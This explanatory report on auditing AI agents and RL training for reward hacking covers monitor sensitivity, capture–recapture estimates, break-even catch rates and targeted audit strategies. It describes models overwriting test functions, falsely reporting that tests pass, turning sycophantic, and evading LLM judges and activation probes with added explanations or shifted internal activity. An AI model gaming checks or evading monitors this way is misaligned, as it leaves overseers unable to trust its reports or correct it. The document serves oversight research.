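An auditor can notice a problem without anybody acting on it, as happened in a check on an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared that check with careful human review. The agent was a deployed product, but an automated test program played the customers. The problems were mistakes rather than exploits. For example, the agent added items to the cart that the customer hadn't ordered.

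In one batch of conversations, people found nine recurring problems, two of which the automated check had caught. In a second batch, of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 defects, but the check had flagged nothing. A company that saw only the check's result for the second batch couldn't have estimated the true defect rate, because the correction for an auditor's errors fails when there are no flags.

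In the check, a language-model judge scored each conversation on whether the agent had understood the customer, kept to the brand's voice and personalised its replies. The judge could also add a note about a suspected bug. A separate gate decided whether the conversation passed, but it checked only for crashes and violations of a few fixed rules, and it did not receive the judge's scores or notes.

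In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote a note about 125. Of these notes, 114 described a problem with the cart or with confirming an order, and the judge filed 113 of those under "brand voice" because its form had no suitable category. The gate passed all 220 conversations. In one type of conversation, the customer mentions a newly discovered dairy allergy while confirming an order. A safe agent would check the cart for dairy before confirming the order, and the judge also filed a failure to do so under brand voice.

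So an automated check's sensitivity is a product:

sensitivity = chance of noticing × chance of recording it usefully × chance of acting on the record

Each chance applies only to problems that got through the previous step. If a judge notices 80% of exploits and records half of those in a usable form, and a reviewer acts on 90% of the records, the sensitivity is 36%. Noticing every exploit would raise it only to 45%, while recording every noticed exploit in a usable form would raise it to 72%. In the ordering agent's check, the chance that someone would act on a record was zero for everything except crashes and broken rules, so a better judge wouldn't have helped with any other problem.

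Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge often detected the defects but the system discarded its notes. They show convincingly that the notes were discarded, but it is less certain that the judge often detected real defects, because they didn't compare its notes with human labels. Two people independently read a sample of 80 conversations and between them flagged 16 (20%), whereas the judge wrote notes about 57% of the conversations it reviewed. If the sample is typical, around two thirds of the notes concerned conversations in which neither person saw a defect. If the notes were connected to the gate, as they recommend, the gate could therefore go from catching almost nothing to blocking more than half of all orders.

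The judge was also better at catching defects visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic or the wrong language, than defects that required comparing several turns. Many exploits by coding agents can only be caught by comparing turns. For example, if an agent edits a test early in a run and later reports that all tests pass, its final message contains nothing suspicious.

### What agreement with employee reports can measure

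OpenAI runs a monitor on the coding agents its staff use. In March 2026 it reported that the monitor had processed tens of millions of transcripts and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity. The monitor had also flagged every case that employees reported.

OpenAI's monitor raised about 1,000 alerts in tens of millions of transcripts, a rate of at most 0.01%. That is far below the 1.9% of *SWE-chat* sessions with severe monitor evasion. OpenAI's agents may behave better, or its monitor may miss more. The two sources may also define severity differently. The rates alone don't show which explanation is right.

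Agreement with the employees sounds like proof that the monitor misses little. Whether it is depends on an assumption that biologists know well from counting fish. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, they catch some, mark them and release them, then come back later and catch some more. If a fifth of the second catch carries marks, the first catch probably contained about a fifth of all the fish. This is called capture–recapture. With a in the first catch, b in the second and m in both,

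total ≈ a × b/m

For an AI system, the monitor's flags can be the first catch and employees' reports the second. Suppose the monitor correctly flags 120 exploits, employees report 20, and 12 exploits are in both groups. The estimated total is 120 × 20/12, or 200. The monitor caught 12 of the 20 reported exploits, so its estimated sensitivity is 60%.

This works only if the monitor is as likely to catch an exploit that employees report as one that they don't. Obvious exploits are easier for both to spot. Suppose a system produces 100 obvious exploits and 900 subtle ones:

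| | Obvious | Subtle | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Flagged by the monitor | 100 | 90 | 190 |
| Reported by employees | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Flagged and reported | 20 | 0 | 20 |

There are 1,000 exploits, and the monitor catches 190 of them, or 19%. But it flagged all 20 of the reported cases, so its estimated sensitivity is 100% and the estimated number of exploits is 190. The 100% is correct for the kind of exploit that employees notice, but it doesn't measure how well the monitor catches the other 900. More reports of the same kind wouldn't change the estimate.

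Even for obvious exploits, a small number of reports leaves the monitor's sensitivity uncertain. If employees reported ten cases and the monitor caught them all, its sensitivity to such cases could still be as low as 74%. If it caught all of 100 reported cases, the lower limit would be 97%.

One of Zhang and colleagues' two readers flagged 15 of the 80 conversations and the other flagged 9, and both flagged 8 of the same conversations. If all the flags were right, capture–recapture gives an estimated total of 15 × 9/8, or about 17, of which the readers found 16 between them. The first reader's estimated sensitivity is 8/9 (89%) and the second's is 8/15 (53%). But both were people reading the same transcripts with the same instructions, and a defect that is hard for one reader to spot is probably hard for the other, so the true total could well be above 17.

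Data based on users' complaints has the same blind spot. An analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions counted misalignment only where the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it did, so it missed anything the developers overlooked. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) went further by having AI judges look for conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then search those for a cause. The users seemed not to have noticed some of the problems the judges found.

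Conversations with a worsening mood were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. Searching these conversations is a good way to find new problems, but it would miss too many violations to give a reliable count. If 10% of conversations had a worsening mood and twice the violation rate of the rest, they would contain only 18% of all violations. The search would be especially likely to miss exploits that leave the user pleased, such as code that cheats to pass every test.

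A better second catch is a random sample of runs that people read closely without seeing the monitor's flags. Every exploit is then equally likely to be in the sample, however subtle it is. The readers can still miss subtle exploits, so they need more time or better tools than the monitor has. The main obstacle is that when the base rate is low, people must read many runs to find a few exploits.

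### Activity that nobody looks at

Everything so far concerns activity that the auditor sees. To get the share of all exploits that lead to action, the three factors have to be multiplied by a fourth:

share acted on = coverage × noticing × recording × acting

The runs left out of audits of deployed systems are rarely random, so an auditor who reads 10% of runs usually can't estimate the total number of exploits by multiplying the number found by ten. OpenAI's simulation study left out business customers' conversations, API traffic, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It also left out Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, except in a separate experiment on internal traffic. Its main rates therefore describe ordinary ChatGPT use, where agents have fewer opportunities to exploit a task.

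Suppose a company's models carry out a million runs. Its monitor reads all 900,000 chat runs, where the base rate of exploits is 0.1%, but none of the 100,000 coding runs, where it is 2%. The chat runs contain 900 exploits and the coding runs 2,000. The company could truthfully say that it monitors 90% of runs, but those runs contain only 31% of the exploits. If the company notices, records and acts on 60% of the exploits in the runs it monitors, it acts on 540 of the 2,900 exploits, or 19%.

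Coverage can also be incomplete within a conversation. In OpenAI's study, the candidate model wrote only one reply, and the graders labelled only the last reply. Preliminary experiments with several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts, but those forecasts were for behaviours that a grader can recognise in one reply. An exploit that takes 20 steps to set up may never appear in a single-turn simulation.

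A larger sample of the monitored activity can't fill any of these gaps. If the company in the example read 60,000 chat runs, found no exploits, and knew the monitor's sensitivity, it could put an upper limit on the exploit rate in chat, but not in the coding runs.

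## Audits inside training, where catching exploits changes their rate

The audits described so far measure a model without changing it. During training, an auditor's verdicts can change how often the model exploits its tasks, because the verdicts affect which behaviour earns a reward.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score usually comes from a simple check, such as running a few tests on the model's code. Developers often have a more reliable check, such as a full test suite or a human reviewer, but it is too expensive to run on every attempt. An exploit that passes the simple check gets the same score as an honest solution, so training makes further exploits more likely. If the more reliable check catches the exploit and the developer lowers its score, training can make further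 exploits less likely.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analysed how exploitation grows when nobody runs the costly check. They call the share of passing answers that are exploits q, and prove that q rises whenever the sum of two terms is positive. The first term, which can be positive or negative, measures whether the changes that make correct answers more likely than rejected ones also favour exploits over correct answers. The second is never negative and is proportional to q, so exploits tend to promote further exploits. In one simulation, correctness rose when q started at 10%, rose and then fell when it started at 30%, and fell throughout when it started at 50%.

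They also trained a small language model to replace digits according to a rule. The simple check looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was right in those two digits and wrong elsewhere. The model's earlier training had included both correct answers and copied hints. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, 99.4% of its answers passed the check, but only 2.2% were correct.

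### The break-even catch rate

A simple calculation shows how often an audit must catch exploits to make them unprofitable. Suppose a pass earns a reward of a, an honest failure earns b and a caught exploit earns c. Honest work passes with probability h. An exploit always passes unless the audit catches it, which happens with probability d, the catch rate. (If the auditor reads only some of the answers, d is coverage times sensitivity.) The average rewards are

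honest work: ha + (1 − h)b

exploiting: (1 − d)a + dc

Exploiting stops paying when the second is lower than the first, which rearranges to

d > (1 − h)(a − b)/(a − c)

For example, with a = 1.2, b = 0.2 and h = 0.3, the audit must catch more than 70% of exploits if a caught exploit scores the same as an honest failure, but only more than 35% if it scores −0.8.

This bar depends on the penalty and on how often honest work succeeds but, unlike the three bars for a fixed base rate, not directly on how common exploits are. On a task the model can never solve honestly, h is zero and the two bars rise to 100% and 50%. Even a perfect auditor that scores exploits as failures then only makes exploiting no better than failing honestly.

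If the auditor wrongly penalises a share f of honest attempts by the same amount, a − c, then d has to be higher, because d − f must now exceed the threshold. For an auditor who reads every attempt, d − f equals s − f, which also determines how well flag rates can be corrected.

The calculation is only a rough guide because it assumes that all exploits are equally easy to catch and that the model has already discovered them. It also compares long-run averages, whereas real training often compares small groups of answers.

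### Where to spend a limited number of checks

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, preprint, October 2026) tested how best to use a check that takes too many resources to run on every answer. Its main experiments used LeetCode programming problems in an environment where models can overwrite the function that runs the tests. The environment came from *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, by Wong, Engels and Nanda. A pass earned a reward of 3.5, an ordinary failure 0.5 and a caught exploit −2.5.

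The model, Qwen3-4B, had already trained without audits until 24.2% of its attempts were exploits. Li and colleagues then trained it for 40 more steps under different audits. All the audits in the table checked a third of the passing answers and used the same penalty, and each was tested in three training runs.

| Answers that received the costly check | Exploitation in the last ten steps |
|---|---|
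| None (one run) | 53% |
| Single passing answers, at random | 46–56% |
| Whole groups, in random order | 36–52% |
| Whole groups, fewest passing answers first | 0–0.2% |

Auditing the groups with the fewest passes first brought exploitation close to zero within about ten steps. It also used about half as many checks as either random method, because the budget was a share of passing answers, which became fewer as exploitation fell. On new problems, models trained with random group audits exploited 49% to 62% of the time, compared with at most 0.3% for models trained with targeted audits.

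The order matters because of how the training method, called GRPO, turns rewards into changes in the model. The model answers each problem 16 times, and these answers form a group. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If k of the 16 answers pass and the rest score as ordinary failures, each passing answer has an advantage of

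√(15(16 − k)/(16k))

| Passing answers in the group | Advantage of each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 1.68 |
| 8 | 0.97 |
| 12 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0 |

An uncaught exploit that is the only pass in its group is therefore reinforced nearly seven times as strongly as one among twelve passes. Checking groups with few passes removes the most strongly reinforced exploits first. In the first five steps, these targeted checks also caught exploits more often, with 55% to 63% of them finding one, compared with 44% to 46% of checks on random groups.

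The break-even rate helps explain why random audits failed. They had about a one-in-three chance of catching each exploit, but with this penalty the break-even rate is 50% on problems the model can't solve honestly. Exploiting those problems therefore still earned more reward on average than attempting them honestly. The targeted audits caught every exploit in the groups they checked, which were mostly groups where honest attempts rarely passed. They missed exploits in groups with many passes, but those exploits had little advantage over the other attempts in their group.

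The penalty mattered as much as the choice of groups. Suppose an audit catches all four exploits in a group that also contains twelve failures. If the exploits then score 0.5, all 16 answers have the same reward and the model learns nothing from the group. A score of −2.5 puts the exploits as far below the failures as they were above them before the audit, so their advantage changes from +1.68 to −1.68. When Li and colleagues checked the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step, a score of −2.5 left exploitation at 0.04%, compared with 46% for a score of 0.5.

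Checking every passing answer didn't make up for a weak penalty. When caught exploits were scored as failures, 1% to 21% of answers in the last ten steps were still exploits, depending on the run. One reason is that some answers solved the problem but also replaced the tests. These counted as correct and kept their full reward, so training kept encouraging the replacement of tests.

Targeted audits also had to cover enough of the passing answers. Auditing 20% of them stopped the exploitation, but auditing 10% left the exploitation rate at 40% and 45% in two runs.

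Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in Countdown-Code, where a model must combine given numbers to reach a target and can cheat by changing the target. About 25% of attempts were exploits at the start. With 28% of passing answers checked, exploitation fell to 0.08% under targeted audits and rose to 50% under random group audits, though the random method had only one run.

Li and colleagues also tried two methods that check answers or groups at random and enlarge each correction to make up for the unchecked ones. On average, these methods push the model in the same direction as checking everything. Both reduced exploitation to about 2% or less, but the models solved 6 to 12 percentage points fewer new problems than models trained with targeted audits. Models trained with every passing answer checked came within about two points of the targeted audits, so the average push doesn't explain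 the loss. Li and colleagues attribute it to randomness in the individual corrections and to how the methods allocated their checks.

Developers want to know whether an audit will work before they pay for a training run. Li and colleagues added up the advantages that exploits would receive on about 1,000 problems at the start of a run, and predicted that exploitation would die out if the total was negative. The prediction was right in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had recorded it in advance. Many of the runs repeat the same design with a different random seed, so they are weaker evidence than 39 separate tests, and the method hasn't been compared with a simpler rule. The size of the total was also a poor guide to how much exploitation would remain. One audit rule produced a more negative total than the targeted audits did, but from a harder starting position it ended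 with 48% exploitation, compared with 31% for the targeted audits.

All of these results assume that the costly check is reliable, because Li and colleagues limited its coverage but kept its sensitivity at 100%. They warn that a check with blind spots would push the model towards those blind spots. They also tested only small models over short periods.

### Detectors that read everything but make mistakes

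Wong and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which a monitor reads every answer but is sometimes wrong. They trained Qwen3-4B in the same LeetCode environment ten times for each monitor. In the basic version, they subtracted 3 points from every flagged answer.

The researchers simulated some of the monitors by taking the correct exploit labels and flipping a random share of them. A 90% accurate monitor of this kind has a sensitivity (s) of 90% and a false-positive rate (f) of 10%. Wong and colleagues calculate that exploiting then earns 0.8 on average, while honest work earns about 1.25 if it succeeds 35% of the time. This is consistent with the break-even formula, since s − f is 80% and the threshold is 65%. At the model's initial success rate of 20%, the threshold would be 80%, so exploiting and honest work would earn the same on average. A 70% accurate monitor has an s − f of 40%,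 which is below both thresholds.

The real monitors were a language model judge and a probe of the model's internal activity, and most runs with them still ended in exploitation. The simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did as well as the real ones or better, even when the real ones had been at least as accurate before training. The simulated monitors' errors were random, so the model couldn't learn to cause them, whereas the real monitors' errors followed a pattern.

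The judge was more likely to miss exploits that came with explanations or apparent test results. Training against the judge raised the share of exploits with an explanation after the code from 5% to 29%, and the share that printed labelled test cases from 5% to 21%. Each feature was only weakly associated with the judge's errors, so neither explains its failures on its own.

Models evaded the probe in two stages. They first learned exploits that the probe already tended to miss. Later, their internal activity changed so that the probe scored the same text lower than it would have before training.

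Sensitivity measured before training was a poor guide to sensitivity during training. Four language model judges performed about equally well beforehand, but the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy during training. In another environment, where a model wrote biographies and could raise its score by inventing facts, a probe caught 68% of exploits in the data it was trained on but only about 30% of those that emerged during reinforcement learning.

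Light or infrequent penalties failed to stop exploitation. Stronger penalties suppressed more of it but also led to more evasion of the probe, and in one of the strongest versions, 40% of runs collapsed into producing only wrong answers. Dropping flagged answers from training instead of penalising them prevented the change in internal activity, but the model still learned exploits that the probe missed.

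Without a monitor, every run on the standard problems ended in exploitation, compared with 60% of runs on an easier set, where the model initially succeeded about half the time. This fits the idea that honest success makes exploiting less attractive. But it doesn't test the break-even formula, because without a monitor, exploiting has a higher expected reward than honest attempts on both sets under that formula.

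Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, tried to prepare a detector for evasion in advance. In their setting, the score comes from a reward model, which predicts which answers people would prefer. They first train a "hacker" model to get high scores while evading an auditor, and keep updating the auditor to recognise the hacker's new tricks. They then freeze the auditor and use it to train a separate model, with the reward

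score × A^γ

Here A is the auditor's estimated probability that an answer is genuine, and γ sets how severe the reduction is. With γ = 3, an answer with A = 0.5 keeps an eighth of its score.

On coding tasks, Llama-3.1-8B gamed the tests in 3.8% of cases before reinforcement learning, 56.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 18.4% after reinforcement learning with the auditor. It also solved slightly more held-out problems with the auditor than without it. The method worked better for sycophancy, where a model abandons a correct answer because the user disagrees. Ordinary training raised the sycophancy rate from 34.1% to 67.6%, while training with the auditor raised it to 36.4%.

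In a test on high-scoring coding answers, the auditor missed 5.2% of exploits and wrongly flagged 5.6% of genuine answers. Exploits kept about 7% of their reward on average. Gaming was still almost five times as common as before training, even though it should rarely be worthwhile under those conditions. This may be because the remaining exploits were mostly ones the frozen auditor couldn't recognise.

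Another result in the paper suggests that the auditor's sensitivity does vary. The auditor's AUROC on coding exploits was 0.84, but error rates of 5.2% and 5.6% would imply at least 0.89 on the same data, so the 0.84 presumably comes from a harder test. Auditors trained only on sycophancy or overlong answers did little better than guessing on coding exploits, with AUROCs of 0.58 and 0.55. Beigi and colleagues expect the frozen auditor to withstand ordinary training because the hacker was trying harder to evade it. Their reasoning is plausible for the exploits the hacker found but less reassuring about those it missed.

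### Fewer exploits or fewer detections

Training against a detector recreates the earlier problem of crude and subtle exploits, because it tends to leave the ones that the detector misses.

Suppose a model has two kinds of exploit, and the detector catches 90% of one kind and 10% of the other, with no false alarms. At the illustration's break-even rate of 35%, the first kind lowers the model's expected reward and the second raises it. The table shows two things that could happen in training.

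| | Before training | Exploits replaced | Exploits reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an easily caught exploit | 9% | 0% | 1.1% |
| Runs with a rarely caught exploit | 1% | 10% | 0.12% |
| Base rate | 10% | 10% | 1.2% |
| Sensitivity | 82% | 10% | 82% |
| Flag rate | 8.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The flag rate falls by almost 90% in both cases, but in one of them the model exploits its tasks as often as before. The detector's overall sensitivity of 82% was well above the break-even rate at the start, but this wasn't enough because an audit's sensitivity has to exceed the break-even rate for each kind of exploit the model can discover.

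More records from the same training run may not show which case is true. Moya and colleagues prove that if the only information about correctness is the cheap check's verdict, a run in which some passing answers are exploits can leave exactly the same record as a run in which all of them are correct. No monitor restricted to that record can tell the two apart, however much data it has. (A monitor that understands the task can do better, because it brings in outside knowledge about what a correct answer looks like.)

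To tell the cases apart, the developer needs to label runs that the detector did not flag, using a check that plays no part in the reward. In the example, 300 unflagged runs picked at random would contain about 27 exploits if new exploits had replaced the old ones, and probably none or one if exploitation had really fallen. The developer could estimate both the base rate and the detector's current sensitivity by repeating this during training and comparing the detector's flags with the new labels each time.

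The second check must also make different mistakes from the first. Wong and colleagues took answers from training runs against one language model judge and gave them to three other judges. The first judge's accuracy had fallen by 43%, and the other three judges' accuracy by 30% to 34%, although the model had never trained against them. Another language model with a similar prompt may therefore miss many of the same exploits. Hidden tests or careful human review are safer choices.

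A fixed set of planted exploits isn't enough to test a judge during training either, because an unchanged judge will catch the same share of them at the end as at the beginning, even if it misses nearly all of the new exploits. Old examples are more useful for testing a probe, because its score depends on the model's internal activity as well as on the text. If the score for the same text falls during training, the model has changed in a way that weakens the probe. Wong and colleagues found such a fall even in some runs where exploitation stayed low, so a low base rate doesn't show that the probe still works.

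The independent labels can also be used for training. In the digit task, Moya and colleagues checked a quarter of the passing answers and used the results to train the model away from exploits. Correctness on new problems reached 95.2%, compared with 2.2% without the checks. The method may not transfer easily. Li and colleagues had to adapt it for Countdown-Code, and exploitation rose to 65% in their one run.

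Once a check's labels affect the reward, the model can learn to exploit that check's errors. A developer who trains on those labels should therefore keep a separate check, with its own random sample of runs, only for measurement.
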